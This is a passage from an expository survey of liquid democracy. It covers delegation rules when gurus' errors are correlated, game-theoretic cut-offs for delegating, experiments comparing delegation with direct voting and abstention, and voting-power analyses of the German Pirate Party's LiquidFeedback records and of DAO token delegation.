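All these results assume that gurus make mistakes independently, which Halpern and colleagues call unrealistic. Gilbert and colleagues relax this assumption by including the public report mentioned earlier, which appears after people have delegated but before the gurus vote. For example, an online organisation might collect delegations before it publishes a security audit. Each voter has one competence when the report is accurate and another when it is misleading, and gurus vote independently once the report is out.

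In the paper's main example, a report is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. One voter is always right if the report is accurate and right 40 percent of the time if it is misleading, for an average of 70 percent. Everyone else is right 60 percent of the time in both cases. If people delegate to whoever is better on average, they all choose the first voter, and the group is right 70 percent of the time. If a large group votes directly, it is almost always right in both cases.

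The loss can be even larger when the report misleads. Suppose the favoured voter's competence is then 0.02 instead of 0.4, making their overall average 0.51, while everyone else's competence is 0.505. In a very large group, direct voting is still almost certain to succeed, but delegation leaves the group with a 2 percent chance of being right after a misleading report.

Concentration alone, without correlation, explains the average loss in this example, because a single guru with a steady competence of 0.7 would also give an accuracy of 70 percent. Spreading the delegated votes over many gurus separates the two effects. If a quarter of 10,000 voters are like the favoured voter, and each receives the votes of three ordinary voters, no guru casts more than four votes.

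| | Accurate report | Misleading report | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average competence, direct voting | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.625 |
| Average competence behind the votes, after delegation | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Group accuracy, direct voting | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Group accuracy, after delegation | 100% | nearly 0% | about 50% |

Weights are tiny and average competence rises by 7.5 percentage points, so both conditions of the lemma hold as the group grows. Yet delegation halves the group's accuracy, a larger loss than with a single guru. The votes of any two of these gurus have a correlation of 0.43, so by the formula for correlated votes, 2,500 of them are equivalent to at most about 2.3 independent gurus. Limiting each guru's weight would not help, because the weights are already tiny.

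Gilbert and colleagues assume that delegations are made before the report appears and can't be changed afterward. In a system such as LiquidFeedback, delegators could still vote themselves. In this example, more than two-thirds of them would have to do so after a misleading report to bring the share of correct votes back above one half. That seems unlikely if they delegated because they did not want to follow the issue.

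### Choosing delegates who are good in both cases

Gilbert and colleagues propose three delegation rules that account for both accurate and misleading reports. Under the most cautious, the intersection rule, people delegate only to neighbours who are better by a set margin in both cases, and only if they have enough such neighbours. An ordinary voter in the last example would reject the favoured voters because they are worse after a misleading report.

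This rule carries over guarantees from the model with a single competence, provided that the original theorem still holds when voters choose from only some of the neighbours who are better in a given case. Gilbert and colleagues warn against assuming this when a theorem relies on one particular way of choosing at random. When the best judges differ between the two cases, the rule may also leave most people voting directly.

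The confounded-set rule accepts more delegates. If a voter has too few neighbours who are better in both cases, it allows those who are better by at least α in one case and worse by at most β in the other. The voter needs enough such neighbours for each case, and then tosses a coin, possibly a weighted one, to decide which kind to use. With α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and a fair coin, a delegation raises expected competence in each case by at least

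½ × 0.2 − ½ × 0.1 = 0.05.

Every delegation raises the sum of the two competences by at least 0.1, so cycles are impossible. Gilbert and colleagues prove this rise in expected competence in general. But the rule does not by itself prevent a few gurus from collecting most of the votes, so guaranteeing accuracy requires a separate limit on concentration.

The certified-path rule lets voters look beyond their own neighbours through several rounds of messages. Suppose Ada has competences of 0.50 and 0.60 for the two cases, Ben has 0.70 and 0.52, and Cleo has 0.90 and 0.75. Ada knows Ben but not Cleo, and Ben knows Cleo. The intersection rule stops Ada from delegating to Ben because he is worse than she is in the second case. But Ben will delegate to Cleo, so if Ada delegated to Ben, her vote would reach Cleo, who is better than both of them in both cases.

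To find such paths, the rule scores each step separately for the two cases. A clear improvement scores +1, a smaller gain, no change or a tolerable loss scores −1, and a larger loss rules the step out. Ada's step to Ben scores +1 and −1, and Ben's step to Cleo scores +1 and +1, so the totals are 2 and 0. Ada may delegate because neither total is negative and at least one is positive. With the same α and β as before, every delegated vote ends with a guru who is better by at least 0.1 in both cases. The rule takes up to 21 rounds of messages, and it limits weights only if no voter is known to too many others.

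None of the three is certain to find every useful delegation. In the earlier example, delegating to voters with a lower average raised accuracy from one half to nearly 1. The intersection rule would leave everyone voting directly in that case, because those delegates are worse when the report is accurate.

The harder problem is telling voters which neighbours would be better judges after an accurate report and which after a misleading one, though voters do not need to know exact competences. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a reputation or certification system might supply this information, but do not say how it would obtain it. An organisation that faces a particular kind of audit only once will have no past record to use. The problem also gets worse with more possible reports. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the condition that guarantees an expected improvement in every case for the confounded-set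 rule holds for two possible reports but fails for three.

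## How much people delegate, in theory and in experiments

The delegation rules discussed so far fix in advance how likely each person is to delegate. Economists instead ask how much people would delegate if they all wanted the group to be right and took each other's behaviour into account.

Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, study a group with a few publicly known experts, who are all equally competent. Everyone else has a competence between 0.5 and the experts' level, and knows their own but nobody else's. Each delegated vote goes to a randomly chosen expert. Votes are independent, voters cannot confer, and all gain equally from a correct decision.

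In an equilibrium, no voter could make the group more accurate by changing only their own behaviour. In every equilibrium where voters of the same kind follow the same strategy, experts vote and non-experts delegate only if their competence is below a cut-off.

### Where the cut-off lies

Suppose a group has one expert with a competence of 0.7 and four other members, whose competences are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.7. Mia is one of the four. If she and the expert were the only people in the group, she should delegate to the expert whenever her competence is below 0.7.

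Suppose instead that the other three non-experts all vote. Mia's choice changes the result only if she disagrees with the expert and exactly two of the three side with her. One of those two votes cancels the third non-expert's vote, which leaves Mia and one other non-expert against the expert. That non-expert has an average competence of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1 of being right, while the expert's odds are 2.33 to 1. Mia should therefore vote if her odds are better than 2.33/1.5, or 1.56 to 1, which corresponds to a competence above about 0.61.

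But the other three may delegate too. If one of them has, the expert holds two votes, and Mia's vote matters only when both remaining non-experts agree with her. Together, those two are more reliable than the expert, so Mia should vote even if she is barely better than a coin toss. If two or more of the others have delegated, the expert has a majority and Mia's choice makes no difference. Weighing these cases by their probabilities gives an equilibrium cut-off of 0.543. On average, fewer than one of the four non-experts delegates. If all four used the cut-off of 0.61 instead, more than half would delegate, and the group would be right 71.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than under direct voting.

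With 15 voters, three of them experts, the cut-off is even lower, at 0.532, so only about two of the 12 non-experts should delegate. An earlier draft of the same research, *Delegation under Liquid Democracy* (Campbell, Casella and colleagues, 2022), calls the predicted rate of delegation "counter-intuitively low". A voter who knows she is right 55 percent of the time should not delegate to experts she knows are right 70 percent of the time.

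The next table compares delegation with abstention, which also gives experts more influence but spreads the extra influence over everyone who votes.

| What the non-experts do | Accuracy, 5 voters with 1 expert | Accuracy, 15 voters with 3 experts |
|---|---|---|
| All vote | 0.717 | 0.832 |
| Delegate below the best cut-off | 0.731 (22% delegate) | 0.843 (16% delegate) |
| Abstain below the best cut-off | 0.724 (40% abstain) | 0.849 (40% abstain) |
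| All delegate | 0.700 | 0.767 |
| All abstain | 0.700 | 0.784 |

The possible gains in accuracy are usually small. In most of the examples that Mooers and colleagues calculate, the best equilibrium raises the frequency of correct decisions by only 1 to 3 percent. Larger gains require an expert who is far better than everyone else. In a group of five where the expert is right with probability 0.9 and the others with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7, both delegation and abstention can raise the frequency of correct decisions by about 14 percent.

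### Good and bad equilibria

Mooers and colleagues prove that some equilibrium with delegation is more accurate than direct voting, for any group size and any number of experts, provided there are at least two non-experts and their competences can come arbitrarily close to one half. Because all members have the same goal, the most accurate combination of strategies must be an equilibrium. Otherwise, some member could make the group more accurate by changing strategy. Voting by everyone is not an equilibrium, because a member who was nearly guessing could help the group by delegating. The most accurate combination must therefore include some delegation and be more accurate than direct voting.

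The proof requires some very weak voters. With an odd number of voters and a single expert whose competence is 0.7, delegation does not help if every other voter's competence is above about 0.604.

The argument doesn't apply to abstention. Suppose everyone in a group of five votes and Mia considers abstaining. Her vote matters only if the other four are tied, and then even a competence of 0.51 is better than the coin toss that would otherwise break the tie. Everyone voting is therefore an equilibrium when abstention is allowed, and in some groups no equilibrium with abstention is more accurate.

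Delegation also allows bad equilibria. If Mia's three colleagues all delegate to the only expert, the expert has four of the five votes. Mia cannot change the result, so she has no reason to vote herself. All four non-experts may then delegate, even though this reduces the group's accuracy to the expert's 70 percent.

With three experts in a group of 15, full delegation is no longer an equilibrium. If 11 non-experts have delegated, the experts hold 14 votes between them. The twelfth non-expert's vote matters only in a 7–7 tie, with two experts on one side and the third on the other. A vote delegated to a random expert then goes to the correct side about 57 percent of the time, so a non-expert with a competence above 0.57 should vote. Full delegation would also be less accurate than full abstention, because random delegation would give a single expert an outright majority about one time in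 five.

### When some voters are partisan

Dhillon and colleagues study groups that contain both truth-seekers, who want the correct option to win, and partisans, who want their side to win whether or not it is right.

In a group of four, suppose one partisan always votes to accept a proposal, one truth-seeker knows the right answer, and the other two truth-seekers know nothing. If the two uninformed voters delegate to the informed one, she outvotes the partisan by 3 to 1. Without delegation, they can ensure the right decision only if one of them votes to reject, which cancels the partisan's vote, and the other abstains. If both abstain, or both vote to reject, the group can end in a tie. The two uninformed voters therefore have to act differently even though they are in the same position, and they may have no way to agree on who does what.

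Dhillon and colleagues show that delegation can make coordination easier if at least one truth-seeker is sufficiently well informed. Truth-seekers then reach the efficient outcome by two rounds of elimination. They first rule out strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, then do the same again, assuming everyone else has done so. Under direct voting, this process does not lead them to the efficient outcome, even in very simple cases.

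This result assumes that voters know who is partisan and who is well informed. If they do not, an uninformed truth-seeker may delegate to a partisan. Dhillon and colleagues prove that, if voters avoid dominated strategies, the best equilibrium with delegation is still at least as accurate as the best one without it. But the worst equilibrium with delegation is less accurate than the best one under direct voting, and a bad equilibrium can arise when too many people delegate to the same few. If voters fail to coordinate, they can have an incentive to delegate more than is efficient.

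Voters might avoid this by deciding one after another. Dhillon and colleagues describe a model by Ben Armstrong and Kate Larson in which everyone sees the delegations made so far, and the process ends when no further delegation would improve the group's accuracy. This is almost the opposite of the simulation in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, where visible popularity led nearly all votes to one person. The difference is that Armstrong and Larson's voters use the information to calculate the effect on the whole group, which would be hard for real voters to do.

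### Students and the hidden prize

Mooers and colleagues tested their predictions in online sessions with participants who were mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In each round, a computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box. Every participant received a message that named a colour and the exact probability that the message was right. The probability was 70 percent for experts and between 50 and 70 percent for the others.

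The participants voted in groups of five with one expert or 15 with three experts, and the experts changed from round to round. Experts had to vote. Non-experts could delegate in some rounds and abstain in others, but never had both options at once.

The researchers ran two versions of the experiment, each with 150 participants. In the first, they did not ask people who delegated or abstained which box they would have chosen, and so had to simulate the results of direct voting. In the second, the computer decided at random whether to count everyone's vote, so people who delegated or abstained had to choose a box too. For each of the two options, each version produced 240 decisions by groups of five and 120 by groups of 15.

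Participants delegated between two and three and a half times as often as in the best equilibrium, while abstention was close to its predicted rate. People with weaker information delegated more, as the theory predicts, but many well-informed people also delegated. Among non-experts with a competence of at least 0.65, 37 percent delegated in groups of five and 27 percent in groups of 15, although none of them should have. In the same competence range, only 9 percent abstained in groups of five and 13 percent in groups of 15.

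Only seven of the 90 people who could delegate in groups of five always delegated, so the participants had not simply settled into the bad equilibrium in which everyone delegates. They were not responding sensibly to each other's choices either, because the more others delegate, the less reason each person has to delegate.

Delegation made groups slightly less accurate than direct voting in three of four comparisons, while abstention did as well as direct voting or slightly better in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising because over-delegation should have only a small effect. In a group of five, a delegation rate of 50 percent, more than twice the ideal, would lose the possible gain from delegation but still leave accuracy at about 0.718, almost exactly the level of direct voting.

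### What the simulated experiments measure

Delegation and direct voting led to the same decision more than 70 percent of the time, so only the remaining decisions could show which was better. To learn more from these, Mooers and colleagues used bootstrapping. They simulated the experiment 100,000 times, each time drawing participants at random from the original sample, with all of their choices, and allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. In each simulation, they checked which rule was right more often when the two disagreed.

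In groups of five, direct voting was right more often than delegation in 70 percent of the simulated experiments. The paper's introduction describes a similar figure as the share of disagreements in which direct voting was right, but in the most common simulated result that share was about 54 percent, with delegation right in the other 46 percent. The two rules disagreed in roughly a quarter of decisions, so their overall accuracy differed by only about two percentage points.

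The 70 percent figure is also fairly weak evidence that delegation did worse, since two equally good rules would each be ahead about half the time. It is the average of 85 percent in the first version of the experiment and 55 percent in the second. Bootstrapping cannot make up for the small number of participants.

### Moving dots

Voters outside a laboratory rarely know the exact probability that they are right. Mooers and colleagues suspected that stating these probabilities might encourage people to compare themselves only with the expert, so they ran a second experiment that left the probabilities out. They recruited 550 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants watched 300 dots move on a screen for one second. A few dots moved together to the left or right while the rest moved at random, and participants had to say which way the few were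 moving.

After answering, half the participants could delegate their vote and the other half could abstain. The experts were the 20 percent of each group with the best recent scores, and they again had to vote. For each option there were 12 groups of five, six groups of 15 and one group of 125, and each group made 120 decisions. In the smaller groups, 5 percent of the dots moved together. The researchers lowered this to 3 percent for the largest group because direct voting by so many people would otherwise have been nearly perfect.

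Campbell and colleagues report that about half of the participants chose to delegate, while between a quarter and a third chose to abstain. Direct voting was the most accurate rule at all three group sizes. It produced the right decision about 65 percent of the time in groups of five and more than 90 percent of the time in the group of 125.

The next table shows how often direct voting came out ahead in the simulated experiments, counting only decisions where the two rules disagreed.

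| Experiment and group size | Direct voting ahead of delegation | Direct voting ahead of abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, 5 voters | 70% | 44% |
| Boxes, 15 voters | 67% | 31% |
| Dots, 5 voters | 87% | 58% |
| Dots, 15 voters | 97% | 69% |
| Dots, 125 voters | 95% | 48% |

The evidence against delegation is much stronger here than in the first experiment, especially for groups of 15. The figures for 125 voters are less reliable because they come from only one group for each option. In most rows, the results for abstention and direct voting are too close to show which is better.

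### Why people delegate too much

Participants in the dots experiment judged their own ability well but overestimated the experts. In the smaller groups, they believed on average that they were right 58 percent of the time, and the true figure was 59 percent. They thought the experts were right 71 percent of the time, but the true figure was 63 percent. In the group of 125, they estimated the experts' accuracy at 70 percent, but it was 59 percent.

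This mistake explains only part of the delegation. By the log-odds rule described earlier, an expert with 63 percent accuracy among four voters with 58 percent accuracy should have just one vote, so nobody should delegate. If the expert's accuracy were 71 percent, one of the four should delegate. In practice about two did, which gives the expert a majority and lowers the group's accuracy from about 66.5 percent under direct voting to the expert's own 63 percent. However, this calculation assumes that all non-experts are equally competent. About one participant in ten did worse than chance over all 120 tasks, and delegation by those people would have helped.

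People delegated more than they abstained even after Mooers and colleagues controlled for beliefs about the experts, so those beliefs do not explain the difference either. The researchers consider whether people avoid abstaining because it seems irresponsible. That might explain too little abstention, but in the first experiment people abstained about the right amount and delegated too much.

People may also delegate because they expect too many poorly informed members to vote. In the first experiment, participants could have corrected this belief because they learned after every round how many others had delegated, but they barely reacted.

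Mooers and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that people find it hard to see the downside of concentrating votes. Someone deciding whether to delegate compares herself with the expert and forgets that others are making the same comparison, whereas someone deciding whether to abstain is more likely to ask who will vote instead. The high delegation rate among people with competences of 0.65 to 0.7 fits this explanation, because delegating makes sense for them only if they ignore everyone except the expert. But the experiments did not test this explanation directly.

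### Groups whose members know each other

In both of these experiments, the researchers chose the experts. Berinsky and colleagues tested whether people can find good delegates themselves. They ran six experiments between March and November 2022 with 168 participants, in groups of 14 to 50 people who already knew one another.

Participants saw a series of topics, such as recognising landmarks or predicting the results of football matches, each with eight questions. Before seeing the questions, they chose whether to answer them themselves or name another member of the group to answer for them. At the end, everyone answered the questions they had delegated. The researchers could therefore compare delegation with direct voting by the same people on the same questions, and estimate the competence of those who had delegated.

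Participants delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases, or 46 percent. The rate ranged from 22 to 80 percent across topics. Less competent people delegated more. According to the fitted curve, someone with a competence of 0.43 would delegate about 61 percent of the time, and someone with 0.88 about 36 percent. People were more likely to choose competent delegates, but the correlation was weak, at 0.17. *Diversity and Expertise in Representative Governance* (Revel, 2023), a thesis that covers the same experiments, reports that those who received delegations were on average more competent than those who delegated.

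Most weights stayed small. Of those who voted directly, 15 percent received one delegated vote, 6 percent two, and about 5 percent five or more. Berinsky and colleagues found that about √*n* people controlled half of the votes in a group of *n*, or about seven people in a group of 50. In one experiment, however, more than half of the votes went to a single participant. Only four delegation cycles occurred across all six experiments, each between two people.

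These findings are evidence against the model of upward delegation, since participants sometimes chose worse judges and spread their choices more widely than the model predicts. But the groups had at most 50 people, so they provide little evidence about how the largest weight would grow in an electorate of thousands.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Berinsky and colleagues conclude that their results support liquid democracy, while Mooers and colleagues urge caution. Yet people delegated close to half the time in both the group experiments and the dots experiment. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counts as success.

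Berinsky and colleagues mainly test whether people delegate as their theorems require, with votes moving to better judges and no one collecting too many. The experiments with boxes and dots would largely meet the first condition, because every delegation went to a designated expert who was, at least on average, more competent. Groups still made no better decisions than under direct voting. In a group of five, two delegations to the same expert are already too many, because they give that expert a majority of the votes.

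The two sets of results on accuracy are closer than their conclusions suggest. Berinsky and colleagues write that delegation was "overall more likely to pinpoint the truth" than direct voting, but Mooers and colleagues point out that delegation in those experiments did not lead to a significantly higher share of correct answers. The evidence in favour of delegation is therefore much stronger on how people choose delegates than on whether groups benefit.

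Delegation might also work better among acquaintances answering general-knowledge questions because their competence varies more. Berinsky and colleagues sort their participants into four bands of competence, with averages from 0.43 to 0.88. A delegate at 0.88 should get nearly five times the weight of a voter at 0.60, whereas in the prize experiment an expert at 0.70 should have got only about twice as much. People below one half can also improve the decision by not voting. Some of this spread is probably due to chance, since eight questions measure competence only roughly, but knowledge of football surely varies more than the messages about the boxes did.

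Who can serve as a delegate may also matter. Friends and colleagues can know who follows football, and different people may think of different delegates. In the other two experiments, participants could delegate only to the designated fifth of the group. The participants in Berinsky and colleagues' experiments received no reward for being right. An experiment that let acquaintances choose their own delegates and paid them for correct group decisions would help to separate these explanations.

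### Does delegation save effort?

Supporters of delegation can reply that these comparisons leave out one of its main benefits, which is that people do not have to study every question. In the prize experiment, everyone received information for free, and in the dots experiment, everyone had to watch the screen and answer before deciding whether to delegate, so neither experiment could show whether delegating saved effort. The participants who knew each other could at first skip eight questions by delegating, so some of them may have delegated to save time rather than to improve the result.

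Mooers and colleagues model a group of three voters, one of whom is an expert. The other two can each pay to become as well informed as the expert. If the expert is right 70 percent of the time and the others delegate to her, the group is also right 70 percent of the time and they pay nothing. If both pay instead, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time.

Whether the non-experts should delegate or become informed depends on the cost of information, but voters deciding separately may not make the best choice for the group. Suppose a correct decision is worth $100 to each of the three voters. If one non-expert has paid to become informed, the other would raise the group's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points by doing the same, which is worth $8.40 to her. If becoming informed costs $10, she would rather delegate. But if both paid, the three voters would together gain $25.20 for a total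 cost of $20.

Abstention can tempt people to rely on the expert in the same way. According to Mooers and colleagues, delegation can spare voters more of the work of gathering information than abstention does, but it can also lead to more mistakes, and in some of their examples the mistakes outweigh the savings. The savings are most valuable when a group faces many minor questions, as with the routine decisions of a large association. Many members of such a group might never study the questions, and direct voting would then produce either uninformed votes or low turnout.

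## Super-voters in a political party and in online organisations

The largest group in these experiments had 125 members. Records from the German Pirate Party and from online organisations that vote with blockchain tokens cover thousands of people over several years, so they better show how votes accumulate when people choose delegates for real decisions. Interpreting these records requires distinguishing a voter's weight from their power, which is the chance that their vote changes the outcome.

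### Weight and power

Kling and colleagues illustrate the difference with three voters whose weights are 5, 4 and 1. If a proposal needs more than half of the ten votes, it passes only when the voter with 5 accepts it and at least one of the others does too. Each of the other two voters therefore changes the result only when the voter with 5 accepts and the remaining voter rejects. These two have the same power, although one has four times the weight of the other.

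The two most common measures of voting power are the Banzhaf and Shapley indices. A voter's Banzhaf index is the share of all possible combinations of the other voters' choices in which that voter's own choice decides the result. The Shapley index is based on adding the voters' weights one by one, in every possible order. A voter's index is the share of orders in which that voter's weight brings the total above the threshold.

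| Weight | Share of all votes | Banzhaf index | Shapley index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Both indices are also probabilities, under different assumptions about the other voters. The Banzhaf index is a voter's chance of deciding the result if everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin. The Shapley index is that chance if everyone else accepts with the same probability *x*, where every value of *x* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The voter with 4 then decides the result with probability *x*(1 − *x*), which averages 1/6.

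In large groups, the two assumptions give very different answers. Suppose 300 people have one vote each, one super-voter has 30, and a proposal needs more than two-thirds of the total weight. The super-voter decides the result when between 191 and 220 of the others accept. This happens once or twice in a million decisions if the others each accept or reject with equal probability, but in 10 percent of decisions under Shapley's assumption.

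### The Pirate Party's records

The German Pirate Party adopted LiquidFeedback in May 2010 to survey its members' opinions, and used it to prepare proposals for a party congress. Kling and colleagues studied daily copies of the party's database from August 2010 to November 2013. In that time, the platform's 13,836 users cast 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals and made 14,964 delegations.

Most voters received no delegations, while a few received a great many. The weights roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 1.38, so a weight ten times as large was about 24 times as rare. Only 38 voters, fewer than 0.3 percent of users, ever had more than 100 delegations. The distribution of delegations became more unequal over the period, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same number and approaches 1 when one person receives them all. Mutual delegations became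 less common.

The best-known super-voter was a linguistics professor at the University of Bamberg. After the party's 2011 congress, members argued about whether a system with such voters was democratic, and many users became inactive. In 2012, the news magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that his vote had been compared to a decree. A vote works like a decree only if the other votes rarely outweigh it, and a list of weights is not enough to determine how often they do.

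Delegates were more active than other users. The median user voted on eight issues, compared with 42 for users who had delegated at some point and 64 for users who had received delegations. Delegators do not seem to have chosen delegates mainly for their opinions. Before the delegation, the two had voted the same way 61 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for two users picked at random.

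### How often super-voters changed the result

Kling and colleagues first removed all delegated votes from the counts, and the result stayed the same in 84.9 percent of cases. They describe the recalculated results as those of a hypothetical direct democracy, but the recalculation leaves out everyone who delegated. Delegators had disagreed with their delegates 39 percent of the time, so if they had voted themselves, delegation might have mattered more or less than the 84.9 percent figure suggests.

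Kling and colleagues then measured each voter's power directly. A voter had potential power in a decision if the result depended on which way they voted. They exercised that power if removing their votes would have reversed the result. Potential power grew roughly in proportion to weight, but exercised power grew much more slowly. On average, users reversed the result in about a third of the decisions they could have determined, and this share was lower for super-voters than for ordinary delegates. Kling and colleagues conclude that super-voters "use their power wisely".

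That conclusion overstates the super-voters' restraint. Suppose the other voters cast 100 votes, 60 of them in favour, and a proposal needs more than two-thirds. A super-voter with 30 votes can make it pass, with 90 votes out of 130, or let it fail. Only making it pass counts as exercised power, because the proposal would also have failed without the super-voter. Whenever a voter can decide a result, one choice reverses what the others would have decided and the other confirms it. A super-voter who tossed a coin would therefore reverse half of these results on average. A third is lower than that, but not by enough to show much restraint.

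Super-voters mostly confirmed results by approving proposals that were already popular. According to a curve that Kling and colleagues fitted to the data, a voter with a weight of 1 approved 69 percent of proposals and one with a weight of 100 approved 76 percent. Users who collected many delegations had not approved proposals unusually often before they received them. Kling and colleagues suspect that social pressure led super-voters to approve more, because votes were public and a super-voter's rejection could defeat a proposal, but they did not test this.

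Delegation also helped proposals pass. Users who voted directly became more critical with experience, and their approval rate fell from about 80 percent to below 50 percent. When Kling and colleagues included the votes that delegates cast for these users, the rate settled at about 70 percent. They see this as protection against stagnation, since proposals typically needed two-thirds of the votes and hardly any would have passed if approval had kept falling. But this is good only if the proposals deserved to pass, and the experienced users who rejected them may have been right.

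We cannot tell from the records whether vote concentration made the party's decisions more or less accurate, because nobody knows which decisions were correct. Delegated votes changed about 15 percent of results, which may have been better or worse than they would have been without delegation. Many of the proposals were probably about what the party should stand for, so they may have had no correct answer.

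### Predicting who can decide a vote

Kling and colleagues also used the party's records to test the power indices against real votes. Both the Banzhaf and the Shapley index underestimated how often super-voters could decide a result, mainly because real voters accept proposals much more often than they reject them. Support for a typical proposal was therefore near the two-thirds threshold, where a large weight is most likely to change the result.

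Kling and colleagues corrected for this with an index they call beta2. Like the Shapley index, it assumes that everyone accepts a given proposal with the same probability, but it draws that probability from a beta distribution fitted to the users' actual approval rates (parameters 3.00 and 1.17, mean about 0.72). In the example with 300 ordinary voters, this raises the super-voter's chance of deciding the result from 10 to about 15 percent.

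The beta2 index came closest to the measured power, with a total squared error of 0.63, compared with 0.90 for the Shapley index and 1.32 for the Banzhaf index. Kling and colleagues fitted and tested beta2 on the same records, so it might do less well on another platform. Correcting the Banzhaf index for approval rates raised its error to 2.22, because the corrected index still treated voters as independent.

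Members evidently tended to like the same proposals, but they did not necessarily make the same mistakes. If voters with a competence of 0.7 judge proposals independently, about 70 percent of them accept each good proposal and about 30 percent accept each bad one. Their votes are then correlated across proposals even though their errors are independent. Nobody can estimate the correlation between errors from these records without knowing which proposals were good, and that correlation strongly affects the accuracy of a weighted majority.

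### Token holders and their delegates

More recent data come from blockchain organisations. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an online organisation whose rules run as programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Members hold tokens that they can buy and sell, and each token normally carries one vote, so voting weights are unequal before anyone delegates. According to The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim*, researchers found that the 100 largest holders in each of four DAOs owned more than 80 percent of the tokens in late 2022 and mid-2023. In two of them, Aave and Uniswap, the five largest holders owned about half.

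DAOs also usually lack transitive delegation. A holder can delegate the votes attached to their own tokens, but the recipient cannot pass those votes on. Any concentration in these organisations comes from ownership and direct delegation, so their data cannot be used to test the effects of long delegation chains.

In *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?*, Hall and Miyazaki (2024) studied 18 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain, with over 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, holders delegated 17 percent of tokens, many of them to the same few popular delegates. Small holders were more likely to delegate than large ones. More active delegates received more tokens, so holders were not choosing at random.

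In an article of the same title for a16z crypto, an investment firm whose research team he advises, Hall adds that the data cover 2021 to 2023 and that delegates voted on only 33 percent of proposals on average. If delegates' activity were unrelated to how many tokens they held, they would have cast about 6 percent of all tokens on a typical proposal. The true share is probably higher, since active delegates attract more tokens.

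Low turnout makes a modest holding powerful. Hall notes that even the most powerful delegates tend to hold a fairly small fraction of the tokens in circulation, but a much larger fraction of the tokens that anyone votes with. MakerDAO, an early lending organisation, was an extreme case. Slides for *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd* cite research finding that, before October 2021, on average only 4.5 percent of its tokens were used in votes and the top voter cast 48 percent of those. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about 2 percent of all tokens were enough to cast nearly half of the votes.

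This makes it hard to tell from delegation rates how often delegation changes results. A delegate with 2 percent of all tokens would almost never change a result at full turnout, but at MakerDAO's turnout would hold close to a majority of the votes cast. Recounting each vote without the delegated votes, as Kling and colleagues did for the Pirate Party, would give a more useful figure. The recount would still assume that delegators would not vote themselves, though in a DAO most of them probably wouldn't.

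Hall and Miyazaki also looked at web pages that list delegates and make it easy to choose one. They compared changes in delegation and voting in organisations that introduced such a page with changes over the same period in those that did not, and estimated that the pages substantially increased both. In a 2025 talk, also called *Liquid Democracy*, Hall puts the rise in delegation at roughly 25 percent.

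The design of these pages may also affect concentration. Hall recommends not sorting delegates by the number of tokens they already have, because sorting them this way encourages people to choose the same few. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) similarly states that delegates who gain early support or are highly visible tend to attract further votes, whether or not they share the wider community's views. This resembles the rich-get-richer models described earlier, and it is consistent with Hall and Miyazaki's finding about activity, since active delegates are also easier to notice.

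*Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd* (2025) comes closest to a field test of accuracy. It examines MakerDAO after it introduced delegation. Delegates were more likely to vote "correctly" if they had expertise relevant to the proposal and shared the token holders' interests. Delegates with potential conflicts of interest tended to vote against the holders' interests. Holders gave more votes to delegates who served them well. When the delegation scheme worked well, the tokens also did better later.

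These results, like the experiments by Berinsky and colleagues, support the view that voters can find good delegates. But "correct" here means good for token holders, which is a narrower standard than the correct answer in a jury theorem. Whether MakerDAO decided better than it would have under direct voting also depends on how many independent opinions it lost.

### Crediting delegators with power

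The indices used for the Pirate Party assign power only to people who vote. Someone who delegates has an index of zero, even if most of a guru's weight comes through them. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2020) extends the Banzhaf index to cover delegators. For every subset of the group, the extended index counts a vote only if its owner, the guru at the end of the chain and everyone in between belong to the subset. A person's power is the share of subsets of the other voters that change from losing to winning when that person joins.

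Suppose Ann, Bob, Cem and Dora are the whole group, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. In the chain from the first section, Ann delegates to Bob, Bob to Cem and Cem to Dora. In a star, all three delegate directly to Dora. The last column of the table gives the expected weight that Grossi and colleagues use, assuming each delegator relies on their delegate with probability 0.5.

| Shape and voter | Ordinary Banzhaf | Delegative Banzhaf | Expected weight |
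|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: Ann | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chain: Bob | 0 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Chain: Cem | 0 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Chain: Dora | 1 | 0.25 | 1.875 |
| Star: Ann, Bob and Cem, each | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Star: Dora | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Dora casts all four votes in both cases, but in the chain she depends on Cem for three of them. The delegative index therefore gives her half as much power there as in the star. Ann has no power in the chain because Bob, Cem and Dora already have the three votes they need, and if any of them is missing, Ann's vote never reaches Dora.

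This fits a system in which a missing delegate breaks the chain, but it does not fit LiquidFeedback. If Cem votes there, he keeps Ann's and Bob's votes, so he casts three of the four votes and decides the result alone. The index assigns him only as much power as Bob, who would cast two votes and could not pass anything alone.

Zhang and Grossi also simulated groups of 30 voters who weighed their own power against the accuracy of whoever cast their vote. When voters valued power as much as accuracy, fewer than 6 percent delegated on average, and power stayed fairly equal. When they cared only about accuracy, most delegated, in chains averaging about 5.5 steps. By this index, a voter never gains power by delegating, so a desire for power can keep votes spread out.

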